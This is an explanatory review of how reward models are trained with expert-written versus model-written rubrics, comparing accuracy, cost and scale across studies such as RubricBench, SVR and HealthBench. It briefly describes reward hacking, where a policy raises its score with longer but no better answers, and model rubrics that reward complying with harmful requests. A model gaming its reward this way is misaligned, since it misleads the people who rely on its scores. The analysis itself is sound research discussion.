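# Expert-written rubrics and synthetic preference data for training reward models: quality, cost and scale

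## Reward models, rubrics and the claim under examination

A reward model is a program, usually a language model, that scores or compares another language model's answers. Developers use the scores to train that other model, called the policy, or to pick the best of several answers it has written. The policy learns to produce whatever gets a high score, so errors in the reward become errors in the policy. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning.

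Developers can guide a reward model with rubrics, which are lists of checkable criteria that a physician, a lawyer or another qualified person writes for a particular question. Writing them is slow and expensive. Developers can also use synthetic data, which language models produce cheaply and in very large quantities. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built *RubricBench*, a test set for reward models with a human-written rubric for every example. They concede that relying on experts keeps the set small and may limit its use for large-scale training. Other researchers make the same point more bluntly. Whether it holds depends on how one defines "rubric" and "synthetic", and on the kind of training.

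### Why open-ended answers need a reward model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is used for tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. A script can compare the answer to an arithmetic problem with the known result, or run code against test cases, and the training algorithm then adjusts the policy towards the answers that passed. Most requests to a language model cannot be checked this way. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a request to explain blockchain to one's grandparents. Many different answers would do, and the request does not mention an essential requirement, which is to avoid jargon.

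A person could grade the answers, but not as fast as training requires. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used sets of about 20,000 prompts and sampled sixteen answers to each prompt, so one pass through a set means grading about 320,000 answers. A reward model does this grading in place of a person.

The classical way to build one starts from comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt and two answers and says which is better. The prompt, the two answers and the label together make a preference pair. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard statistical model for such data, assumes that each answer has a hidden numerical quality r, its reward, and that

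P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 1/2, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. The reward model is a neural network that outputs one number per answer. A developer fits it by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all pairs, which makes the labels in the data as probable as possible.

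*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the formula uses only the difference, adding the same amount to the score of every answer to one prompt changes nothing. A score of 4.2 therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The text also warns that pairs of very similar answers can yield noisy and expensive labels, which is one reason not to judge a preference dataset by its size alone.

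### From a single number to a written judgement

A reward model of this type is scalar, meaning that it gives each answer a single number without an explanation. This opacity causes practical problems. Gunjal and colleagues write that preference-based reward models tend to overfit superficial features such as length, formatting quirks and annotator biases. A policy trained against such a model can raise its reward by writing longer answers that are no better, which is a simple case of reward hacking.

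Researchers responded by having reward models generate text. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes scalar models, which produce only a number, from semi-scalar models, which produce a written critique and a number, and generative models, which produce only text. A program then extracts the score from the generative model's text. The paper also separates pointwise models, which score each answer individually, from pairwise models, which pick the better of the answers given. A generative reward model is close to what practitioners call an LLM judge, a language model that evaluates answers.

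Writing out reasons makes a verdict easier to inspect, but the reasons may still be unsound, so the criteria matter as well as the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues argue that a judge without explicit constraints often invents a critique to justify a preference formed on other grounds. *RightDiff* (2026) cites recent studies in which reward models reached the right verdict without a faithful evaluation behind it.

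A small experiment by Liu and colleagues gives an idea of how much. Language models judged a set of difficult chat examples with no stated principles, with principles they had written themselves, and with principles that had passed a filter. The filter kept only those under which the scores agreed with the known correct label. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 76.1% without principles, 75.9% with its own and 77.8% with the filtered ones. Gemma-2-27B, a smaller open model from Google, scored 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0% under the same conditions. Because the filter used the correct labels for the same examples, a judge could not reach the last figure in each series unaided. The results do suggest that some of the principles a model drafts are useful, and that the difficulty is identifying which ones.

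### Rubrics and the rubric reward

A rubric sets out the criteria in advance. The word comes from education, where teachers grade essays against a list of requirements. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs. Under this definition, the criteria are written in natural language, have explicit relationships to one another, divide quality into independent units, and allow different evaluators to check each unit and get the same result. Some rubrics ask for a grade on each dimension. Others, which the survey calls atomic, turn every criterion into a yes-or-no question. RubricBench uses atomic rubrics with two to ten items each.

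An expert rubric, or gold rubric, is one that qualified people have written and reviewed and that others treat as the standard. The meaning of "qualified" varies. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. In RubricBench, where general chat makes up more than a third of the examples, Zhang and colleagues describe the same rubrics as both "expert-annotated" and "human-annotated". Two annotators work independently, and a senior reviewer merges their versions. Evidence about one kind of expert may not apply to the other.

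To turn a rubric into a reward, a judge decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it, and a program computes the weighted share. If criterion j has weight w_j, and c_j is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it does not, then

reward = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j.

Suppose a user asks for a walking tour for elderly visitors. A rubric might require a route without stairs (weight 5), regular places to rest (weight 3) and a statement of the total distance (weight 1). An answer that avoids stairs and states the distance but leaves out places to rest gets a reward of (5 + 1) / (5 + 3 + 1) = 6/9 = 0.67. An answer that includes places to rest and the distance but has stairs on the route gets 4/9, or 0.44. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length.

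Gunjal and colleagues use this explicit form of the reward and set the weights by category: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones, and 0.9 for pitfalls, which they phrase positively ("the response avoids misinformation") so that avoiding the error earns the credit. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall grade from 1 to 10. This did better overall in their experiments, but it hides how the criteria combine. They point out that a verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion, such as "the final number is correct". Their employer, Scale AI, sells human annotation, so it has a commercial interest in their findings about the value of expert work.

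### Who supplies what

People often speak of expert rubrics and fully synthetic data as if they were the two ends of a scale. They differ in more than one respect. Data for a reward model can have up to four ingredients:

- the prompt
- the answers
- the preference label that says which answer is better
- the criteria by which one judges

A human or a model can supply each of these separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists ordinary annotators, expert raters, AI feedback and automatic verifiers as possible sources for the labels alone.

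RubricBench combines existing preference data with new rubrics. Zhang and colleagues selected difficult examples from three benchmarks (HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench2) and had people write rubrics from the instruction alone, without seeing the answers. *Rubricon* (2026), a study from Handshake AI, another firm that sells expert annotation, describes the released set as a task, two answers from language models and a human preference label, to which the experts' rubrics were added.

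| Data | Prompts | Answers | Preference labels | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench, by Zhang and colleagues | existing benchmarks | models | humans | humans |
| Medicine and science sets of Gunjal and colleagues | existing datasets | the policy, during training | none | models, working from reference answers |
| Synthetic preference data in general | humans or models | models | models | often none |

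Model-written criteria may still reflect human judgement. In *OpenRubrics* (2025), a model derives each rubric by contrasting a chosen answer with a rejected one, and a filter keeps only rubrics that are consistent with the preference label. If a person supplied that label, their judgement shaped the rubric even though a model wrote it. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) observes that automated rubric methods often need reference answers or labelled pairs, and that both can be unavailable or expensive. We can therefore learn little from comparing "expert" with "synthetic" data until we know which parts of each dataset people supplied and which parts models generated. If two datasets differ in their prompts, answers and criteria, we cannot attribute a difference in results to the rubrics alone.

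### Three things called training

"Training" is just as loose a word here, and researchers use it for at least three procedures.

(a) *Fitting a reward model to preference pairs.* The Bradley–Terry procedure above fits a scalar reward model to labelled pairs. The model does not take a rubric as input, so an expert rubric can help only indirectly, for instance by making the labels more accurate.

(b) *Training a model to write or apply rubrics.* *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) splits the reward model in two. A rubric generator reads the prompt and writes criteria. A judge then reads the prompt, both answers and the rubric, reasons about them, and picks the better answer. Training aims to make the judge's choice match the known preference label as often as possible. Liu and colleagues take a similar approach with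 a single model that writes its own principles and critiques. Given two or more answers, the model receives a reward of 1 if it scores the answer labeled best highest, and −1 otherwise. In both designs, the training signal comes from preference labels. An expert rubric could serve as a demonstration of good criteria, but neither objective requires one.

(c) *Using rubrics directly as rewards in reinforcement learning.* For each prompt, the policy generates several answers, and a judge scores each one against the prompt's rubric. The algorithm then compares each score with the group's average and makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. Gunjal and colleagues do this with an algorithm called GRPO.

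In procedure (c), too, the effect of a score depends on the other scores in the group. If the walking tour that earned 6/9 is grouped with answers that earned 4/9, 3/9 and 1/9, it is well above the average of 0.39, and the policy learns to write more like it. If the other answers earned 8/9, 8/9 and 9/9, it is below the average of 0.86, and the same text becomes less likely. If all the answers earn the same score, the policy learns nothing from the comparison about which to prefer.

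Dataset size means the number of labelled pairs in (a), the number of pairs or worked examples of rubrics in (b), and the number of prompts with a rubric in (c). Each rubric in (c) can score any number of new answers from the policy. At Gunjal and colleagues' rate of sixteen answers per prompt, a thousand expert rubrics would support sixteen thousand scored answers in a single pass, but those answers would cover only a thousand prompts.

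### The concession as an argument

The remark that raises the whole issue is one sentence in the limitations section of the RubricBench paper. Relying on expert annotation for gold rubrics, Zhang and colleagues write, restricts the scale of the benchmark compared with fully synthetic datasets, "potentially limiting its utility for large-scale training purposes". They don't say which kind of training they mean, and the "potentially" is theirs. They offer no argument for the remark, but one can be spelled out:

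- **Premise 1.** Expert rubrics are better than those that models write.
- **Premise 2.** Experts cannot produce them in large numbers at acceptable cost.
- **Premise 3.** Models can produce synthetic data in large numbers.
- **Premise 4.** Training needs the large numbers.
- **Conclusion.** Expert sets serve for evaluation rather than for large-scale training.

The argument depends mostly on premises 2 and 4. If a few thousand expert rubrics were enough to train on, their scarcity would be only an inconvenience. If experts could write a million of them at a reasonable price, it would not matter how much data training needs. Premise 1 explains why the conclusion is regrettable, since switching to synthetic data loses nothing if the quality is the same. Premise 3 supplies the alternative to expert rubrics.

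None of the four premises is unusual. On the first, RubricBench reports that judges are roughly 27 percentage points more accurate with a human rubric than with their own. Chen and colleagues describe the first two as the field's common view, that human expertise remains the gold standard but costs too much for routine use. *CDRRM* (2026), which proposes an automated method, calls rubrics by experts "fundamentally unscalable". Neither passage gives a figure for the cost. On the third, Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write rubrics for their two sets of about 20,000 prompts, citing the scarcity of human-written rubrics. They also support the fourth when they say that preference-based reward models require large volumes of comparisons, but this applies to procedure (a), where rubrics play no direct part, and does not show how many rubrics procedure (c) needs.

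The first premise has a similar gap. RubricBench measures whether a judge with a given rubric picks the answer that people preferred. It does not train a policy, so it does not test whether a rubric that settles hard comparisons also produces a better policy after thousands of training steps. There is some reason for caution, because *Many Voices, One Reward* cites earlier work which found reward models to be brittle proxies for the quality of the resulting policy. Chen and colleagues warn that poor rubrics can make a model's judgement worse than using no rubric, so premise 3 has to mean usable synthetic data, not just a lot of it.

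RubricBench is also an awkward example of its own thesis, because the price of experts is only one possible reason it holds 1,147 pairs. Zhang and colleagues discarded easy pairs and kept those that are complex, that contain hidden reasoning errors, or in which the worse answer looks better because it is longer, tidier or more confidently worded. This filtering shrinks a dataset whatever the rubrics cost. It also selects pairs that make a good test, which may not be the pairs that make good training data.

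Even if all four premises are granted, the conclusion follows only if a training set must be entirely expert or entirely synthetic. The four ingredients can also be combined so that a small amount of expert work guides or checks a large amount of machine output. There is a hint of this in the results of Zhang and colleagues, who compared rubrics from five automated methods with the human ones. The method that recovered the largest share of the human criteria, 53.8%, started from high-level criteria that people had curated.

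## How much better expert rubrics are

Premise 1, that experts write better rubrics than models do, rests mainly on one controlled comparison. When only the rubric changes, model judges pick the answer people preferred about 26 percentage points more often with human rubrics than with ones they wrote themselves. But the comparison uses pairs of answers chosen to mislead judges, and a result published three months later by another group came within 0.3 points of the human one without any handwritten rubrics. Expert rubrics also have faults, both in RubricBench and elsewhere.

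### Building RubricBench

Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs with a complex instruction, a worse answer that looks better, or unsound reasoning. A worse answer counted as misleadingly long if it was at least 1.5 times the length of the preferred one. To find unsound reasoning, they had judge models reason through each example and looked for at least two kinds of fallacy, such as an invented step, a contradiction or a dropped constraint. General chat makes up 36.5% of the resulting pairs, coding 23.9%, science and mathematics 23.8%, instruction following 8.8% and safety 7.0% (about 80 pairs).

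Nine annotators then wrote the rubrics. They were practitioners and doctoral candidates in computer science or related fields, so "expert" here means someone who knows the subject and has experience evaluating language models, a looser standard than a physician or lawyer would meet. The annotators did not see the answers, because one who already liked an answer might have written criteria to fit it. Most rubrics have four to six criteria.

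The senior reviewer merged the two annotators' drafts for each prompt, keeping the criteria they agreed on and cutting subjective or inessential ones. The team then checked for contradictions, overlaps and criteria with no basis in the prompt. They also spot-checked the safety and reasoning tasks and tested whether the rubrics could still separate good answers from bad ones outside the benchmark. A team therefore wrote and reviewed the human rubrics, whereas a model's rubric is usually a first draft.

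### The rubric gap

Zhang and colleagues ran each judge with the same settings without a rubric, with a rubric the judge had written from the instruction, and with the human rubric. They measured preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the answer people preferred.

| Judge (developer) | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from own to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
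| DeepSeek-v3.2 (DeepSeek) | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash (Google) | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro (Google) | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus (Alibaba) | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |

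(The paper prints a gain of 27.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, but the two scores beside it differ by 28.3.)

The benchmark has 1,147 pairs, so chance would move a score by a point or two, which is too little to explain the gap. The gap is about the same for weak and strong judges. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can evaluate well once they have the criteria but fail to find the criteria themselves.

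Without a rubric, DeepSeek-v3.2 and GPT-4o-mini score below the 50% expected from random guessing, partly because the filter favours pairs whose worse answer looks better.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement in *Support Vector Rubrics* and also found an advantage for human rubrics. GPT-OSS-120B reached 59.0% with its own rubric and 83.1% with the human one, a gap of 24.1 points. But they found no average benefit from self-written rubrics across five judges (57.3%, against 57.4% without a rubric). GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 56.1% without a rubric to 51.8% with its own, whereas Zhang and colleagues had seen an improvement. Its accuracy without a rubric was also higher than the 40.2% in the original study, although the two groups used nearly identical prompts.

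Extra computing does not bring model-written rubrics up to the level of human ones. When Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 rubrics per prompt instead of 4, GPT-4o-mini fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed between 56.7% and 57.5%. When Gemini-3-Flash revised its own rubric, its score went from 58.0% to 58.6% and then to 58.2%. With criteria drawn at random from the human rubrics, it reached 75.4% with two criteria and 85.3% with eight. The two experiments are not strictly comparable, since one adds whole rubrics and the other adds items from a reviewed list, but Gemini-3-Flash still scored higher with two random human criteria than with any rubric it wrote itself.

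### What the models' rubrics leave out

To find out what separates the two kinds of rubric, Zhang and colleagues matched them item by item. Suppose the human rubric has M criteria, of which the model's rubric recovers H, and the model's rubric has K criteria, of which U match nothing on the human list. Then

recall = H / M and hallucination rate = U / K.

If people wrote five criteria and a model wrote fifteen, and three of the model's criteria together cover two of the human ones, recall is 2/5 = 40% and the hallucination rate is 12/15 = 80%. Two criteria match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers, so "is the explanation detailed?" does not match "does it mention concept X?". A language model did the matching and agreed with human checkers on 79% of a sample of 200.

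Five automated methods had recall of 26.3% to 53.8% and hallucination rates of 54.1% to 76.2%. Recall is the more informative measure, because judges do much better when they have the missing criteria. But it has no human baseline, since the paper's agreement checks do not measure how much of one annotator's draft the other would have recovered. That figure may be well below 100%.

"Hallucination" is a misleading name for the second measure, because it counts any model criterion missing from the human list, even a sound one, and the senior reviewer had shortened the human lists on purpose. Writing more criteria can also raise the rate. Three of the five methods write 13 to 15 per prompt, and a model that wrote 15 and recovered all five on the human list, once each, would still have a hallucination rate of 67%.

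The same paper contains a fairer test, in which Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, rated how necessary 574 human-written and 732 model-written criteria were to the request. It gave the lowest grade, defined as hallucinated or irrelevant, to 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the human-written ones. By this measure, models invent requirements almost twice as often as people do, but far less often than three times in four. A larger share of the model-written criteria were also strict but unnecessary (13.7%, against 8.4%).

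*RubricRAG* (2026) found a similar pattern in health questions. It compared generated rubrics with human ones and concluded that models capture the general intent but miss fine-grained clinical criteria. However, its scores measure similarity to the human rubrics, so using them to judge quality also assumes that the human list is the right one.

#### "Convert SQL to Mongo for all cases"

One example from RubricBench shows how a plausible rubric can reverse a verdict. A user asks for generic Java code that converts SQL queries into queries for the database MongoDB, and wants it "to handle all the cases". No short program can do that. The human rubric therefore requires the answer to acknowledge that covering all cases is unrealistic, define which queries it supports and excludes, and implement the conversion for the supported ones.

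The model's rubric is based on a literal reading of the request. It requires particular software libraries that the user never mentioned, a specific design pattern, and complete coverage.

Answer A presents a partial converter, built on text patterns, as if it handled everything. Answer B explains that full coverage is infeasible and offers a converter for a limited subset. Under the human rubric, A fails the first two requirements and B wins. Under the model's rubric, A passes the implementation checklist and B fails for being incomplete. Even a judge that applied each rubric flawlessly would choose the better answer only with the human one. In another pair, a user asks what savings of 120,000 will come to after 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human rubric favours asking for the rate, while the model's favours assuming 3% and calculating the total.

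#### Safety, and the instructions for writing a rubric

The widest gap is in safety. Gemini-3-Flash picked the preferred answer in 25.3% of safety pairs with its own rubrics and 91.3% with the human rubrics. DeepSeek-v3.2 rose from 31.3% to 95.0%. As in the database example, the gap arises because the model's rubric checks whether the answer delivers what the user asked for, even when the request should be refused, while the human rubric checks for a refusal.

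Part of this may come from the instructions the two kinds of author received. The annotators' guidelines listed safety among the areas a criterion could cover. The model was told to write a checklist to test whether an answer "strictly and accurately follows all directives" in the request. A model that follows this instruction literally will write a checklist that tests for compliance even when the request is harmful. Sun and colleagues used a different prompt, in which they also told the model to think about likely failures. With that prompt, Gemini-3-Flash scored 50.0% on safety, but its overall accuracy hardly changed (60.1%, against 58.1%). This is suggestive at best, since there were only 80 safety pairs and the set-ups differed in other ways, but the safety gap seems to depend on the prompt, while the overall gap mostly does not.

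### Ordinary prompts and learned criteria

RubricBench leaves out the easy pairs that make up most of its sources, so the gap measured on it is weak evidence about the average prompt. Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-120B on three general benchmarks for reward models, RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. It averaged 87.0% without a rubric, 78.5% with rubrics it wrote itself, and 87.2% with criteria from Sun and colleagues' method. Skywork, a scalar reward model, scored highest at 90.3%.

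Nobody has written human rubrics for these three sets, so we don't know how much better they would be than self-written ones there. But a judge that is right 87% of the time without a rubric can gain at most 13 percentage points from one. If human rubrics did show a large advantage over self-written ones on such pairs, much of it would come from self-written rubrics making the judge less accurate.

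It is hard to say which kind of pair is more like the pairs in training. Sixteen answers from one policy to one prompt are likely to be similar in quality and so hard to tell apart, but nobody selected them for having a worse answer that looks better.

SVR, a method from Sun and colleagues, is the most serious challenge to premise 1. It is based on the idea that a model asked for a rubric describes what a good answer looks like in general, whereas a useful criterion separates two answers that are nearly equally good. They therefore have a language model read pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, and propose criteria that the preferred answer meets better than the rejected one. After removing duplicates, they keep a bank of about a thousand criteria for all prompts.

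For a prompt x, a small neural network gives each criterion i a relevance α_i(x), which is zero for most of them. A second learned number, w_i, expresses how much the criterion counts in general. The judge compares answers A and B on the criterion and returns z_i, which is positive if A does better and negative if B does. The method then computes

F = Σ α_i(x) w_i z_i

and prefers A if F is above zero. Suppose A does better on "answers only what the user asked" (combined weight 0.6, z = 1.25), and B is slightly ahead on "has a clear structure" (combined weight 0.2, z = −0.25). Then F = 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70, and A wins. The training loss is −log σ(F), plus a penalty for choosing near-duplicates. This is the Bradley–Terry loss from the standard recipe, so SVR is in effect a Bradley–Terry reward model that works with readable criteria.

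Training runs for three rounds. After each of the first two, the method selects the pairs that the model still gets wrong or gets right only narrowly. For each pair, a language model writes a plausible but worse alternative to the preferred answer, and these new contrasts yield new criteria. For each new prompt, the method selects six criteria from the bank before the judge sees any answers.

On RubricBench, this raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 59.0% to 82.8%, against 83.1% with the human rubrics. The bank also worked without retraining for four other judges, which scored between 77.4% and 82.4%. It still fell short on safety, at 83.8% against 92.5%. Only 33 of its criteria concern safety, because HelpSteer3 contains few pairs in which the right answer is a refusal.

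A machine-written rubric can therefore match a human-written one on this benchmark, but the process still relies on human judgement, in the form of preference labels on 36,591 training pairs. Methods that work without such labels do much worse. The best rubrics in *Rubricon*, which uses none, reach only 59.8%, even when the evaluation is limited to pairs with clearly different scores. This evidence suggests that models lack information about which answers people prefer more than they lack skill in phrasing criteria.

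The result may partly reflect similarities between the training and test data, since HelpSteer3 is also one of the sources of RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed the 4.86% of training examples whose wording overlapped with the test sets, but similar prompts and annotators remain in both. These similarities cannot fully explain the result, because SVR also performs well on pairs built from programming and science tests outside HelpSteer3.

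Coding and science supply nearly half of RubricBench, but SVR rarely selects criteria about them. Of more than 45,000 selections on the benchmark, 32 went to criteria about code and 2 to criteria about science and mathematics, while about a third went to the 33 safety criteria. When the selected criteria were given equal weights, accuracy fell to 64.3%. SVR probably does not succeed by finding the criterion an expert would have written. It may have learned general signs of a worse answer, such as material the user did not ask for, which RubricBench's filter makes common. If so, its success shows that a method can score well on these pairs without human rubrics, but is weaker evidence about prompts that need specialist knowledge. The SVR paper states that it did not test whether better criteria lead to a better policy.

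### When the rubric is right and the judge is wrong

Even with human rubrics, the strongest model judges are right only about 85% of the time. To see how much of the remaining error comes from the judge, Zhang and colleagues had two people judge 100 of the pairs. With human rubrics, the people were right 92% of the time and Gemini 83%. With rubrics that Gemini had written, accuracy fell to 61% for the people and 54% for Gemini.

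On 100 pairs, the difference between 92% and 83% is nine verdicts, so it is a rough estimate of how often the judge misapplies a good rubric. The larger fall to 61% shows that a poor rubric can mislead people too. Chen and colleagues report a finding from ProfBench, a benchmark of professional tasks, that models overrate answers when scoring them against their own rubrics. The fall to 61% rules this out as the main cause of the rubric gap in RubricBench, because if it were, people using Gemini's rubrics should have done well. The study didn't test people judging without a rubric, so it doesn't show how much the human rubrics helped them.

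The judges' errors follow a few patterns. In one case, the rubric required complete replacement code. The judge marked answer B as failing this but chose it anyway for its better explanation. In another, the rubric required a real National Football League quarterback and screenplay format. Answer A had the format but an invented player, and the judge chose it because it met four of the five criteria. Zhang and colleagues class this as a weighting error. Yet their rubrics have no weights, and an unweighted rubric reward also counts the criteria an answer meets. A thoughtful reader can tell which criteria in a human-written rubric matter most, but that priority can be lost when a program adds up the items.

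Sometimes the rubric doesn't distinguish between the two answers. In a pair about drinking water, both answers met every criterion, so the judge chose between them based on something that wasn't in the rubric.

### How good the gold standard is

Sun and colleagues compared the verdicts of their method, SVR, with those of a judge using the human rubrics. Both were right on 798 pairs and both wrong on 42. Only SVR was right on 152, and only the judge on 155. Always choosing the correct verdict when they disagreed would give 96% accuracy, so the human rubrics leave much room for improvement.

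Some of the human rubrics' failures are easy to recognise. When a user wanted a polite email reply saying that there were no partners yet and that they would follow up later, the rubric rewarded completeness and so favoured a long reply with topics the user had not raised. For a piece of fiction, the verdict depended on whether the answer named a particular breakfast item. SVR failed differently. When a user asked for a self-introduction to be polished, it favoured a tidy list of suggestions over the polished text. Of the 42 pairs that both got wrong, Sun and colleagues attribute 18 to matters of taste and 5 to probable mistakes in the preference labels.

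RubricBench's annotators were not clinicians, and physicians might write better rubrics. HealthBench has the most data on whether physicians agree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases, nearly all of which had two graders, so two physicians agreed a little more than three quarters of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance, because the physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. Two graders who said "met" at random 77% of the time would agree in 0.77² + 0.23² = 65% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite HealthBench's own range for agreement between physicians, 55% to 75%.

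Most of the variation in physicians' judgements comes from the particular case being graded. Differences between criteria account for 15.8% of it, and differences between physicians, such as how strictly they grade, for only 2.4%. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain. Clearer prompts would therefore help, but missing context and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of the variation.

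These figures cover 34 criteria that HealthBench shares between questions. According to *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), these make up 14.1% of the total, and one applies to a question only if at least two thirds of the clinicians found it relevant. Physicians wrote the other 85.9% for individual questions. Agreement on those could be higher, since a specific fact is easier to check, or lower, since no panel had approved them. Some expert sets do check agreement on finished criteria. In *PRBench* (2025), a set of legal and financial tasks from Scale AI, an independent expert marks each one "agree" or "disagree".

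Criteria can be medically sound and still be badly designed for grading. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) had five language models look for design faults in the 1,135 physician-written criteria of HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench built on clinicians' own conversations with chatbots. A majority of the models flagged 55.9% of the criteria as misdirected or too rigid and 11.3% as bundling several requirements into one, and found a requirement missing from the rubric in 89.1% of conversations. These rates are weak evidence, because the models barely agreed on which criteria were at fault. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

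Dixit and Hosseini's experiment on bundled criteria is more solid. Suppose a criterion gives 6 points for naming at least one of three warning signs. An answer that names one gets all 6. If each sign becomes a separate criterion worth 2 points, the same answer gets 2. If the original criterion requires all three signs, splitting it raises the score of an answer that names two from 0 to 4. Dixit and Hosseini split such criteria and had the same model grade the same answers again. Scores fell by 8.2 to 15.9 percentage points in conversations with an "at least one" criterion and rose by 18.9 in those with an "all of" criterion. The ranking of the six models they compared did not change. They acknowledge that the physicians may have meant exactly what they wrote, but a policy trained on the bundled "at least one" criterion would learn to stop at one warning sign, while a policy trained on the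 split criteria would learn to name all three.

*Rubricon* reviewed many expert datasets before choosing some to test its generator against. The paper comes from Handshake AI, which sells expert annotation and so has little commercial reason to find fault with experts, though the paper also promotes an automated alternative. It dropped ProfBench's chemistry rubrics because some criteria were vague or hedged and the requirements for numerical precision were inconsistent. It also reports that non-experts who applied 367 ProfBench criteria agreed with the experts' verdicts only 64.0% of the time, compared with 72.5% for GPT-5 mini. Criteria of this kind evidently require some expertise to apply as well as to write.

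They also found that HealthBench's human-written answers, which they had planned to use as reference solutions, do not score highly under its own rubrics. Either the human answers are poor, or the criteria require more than a competent person would put in a reply. An example in the paper makes the second explanation plausible. A user writes that a friend has eaten peanuts, has a badly swollen throat and is struggling to breathe. Two language models both advised calling emergency services at once, using an adrenaline injector if there was one, and not relying on over-the-counter medicine. Their answers scored 0.21 and 0.34 out of 1 under the physicians' rubric. A policy trained on that rubric could more than double its reward, but whether this would help the user depends on what the remaining criteria require.

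## What expert rubrics cost and how many exist

Premise 2 is that experts cannot write rubrics in large numbers at an acceptable cost. This is true of only some rubrics, since published figures for the time needed to write one range from about 18 minutes to about 28 hours. At 18 minutes each, a hundred thousand rubrics would cost around three million dollars, which a large AI developer could afford. At 28 hours each, they would take about 2.8 million hours of skilled work.

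### Eighteen minutes per rubric

The most detailed cost record comes from a medical paper, *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), which tested Hyperscribe, software that turns the audio of a consultation into entries in the patient's chart. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, paid for the work and employs several of the researchers. It does not sell annotation, but it gains from any cheap way of testing its product.

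The study covered 823 cases, 736 from real consultations and 87 synthetic. For each case, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes that versions of the software had written, and marked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote weighted criteria, starting either from a blank form or from a starter rubric filled in from the case. A language model scored each of those two notes three times under the new rubric, which passed only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest.

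In one paper, twenty clinicians spent 919 hours over five months and produced 3,108 accepted rubrics. That is 17.7 minutes each, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. The hours include reading cases, ranking notes and reviewing scores as well as writing rubrics. The same paper also reports that the clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 (about half) passed the test, and that the team used 1,646, or two per case. Counting only the rubrics used, each took 33.5 minutes and cost about $56.

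Several features kept the cost down. The rubrics were short, with a median of five criteria. Two criteria were compulsory: the note had to be complete and could not repeat what the chart already contained. The cases already existed, so nobody had to invent a question. An automatic test replaced a human reviewer.

Shah and colleagues also had o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, write one rubric per case from the same materials. The 823 rubrics cost about $14 in total, or $0.02 each. A clinician's rubric cost roughly 1,500 times as much.

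### Do the cheap rubrics rank notes the same way?

Shah and colleagues checked whether a model's rubric and a clinician's ranked the same notes in the same order. Each of seven versions of Hyperscribe wrote ten notes per case, and each rubric ranked the ten. Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of notes they put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Ten notes make 45 pairs, so if two rankings agree on 32 and disagree on 13, tau is (32 − 13) / 45 = 0.42. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

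| Main change in the software | Median score of the notes | Tau, two clinicians' rubrics | Tau, clinician's and model's rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.0% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| New prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Structured parameters | 83.6% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Section-based detection | 83.3% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Newer language models | 94.7% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Switching models to cut cost | 94.8% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
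| Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

With the four older versions, two clinicians' rubrics agreed clearly better with each other than either did with the model's. With the three newer versions, the model's rubric agreed with a clinician's at least as well as a second clinician's did.

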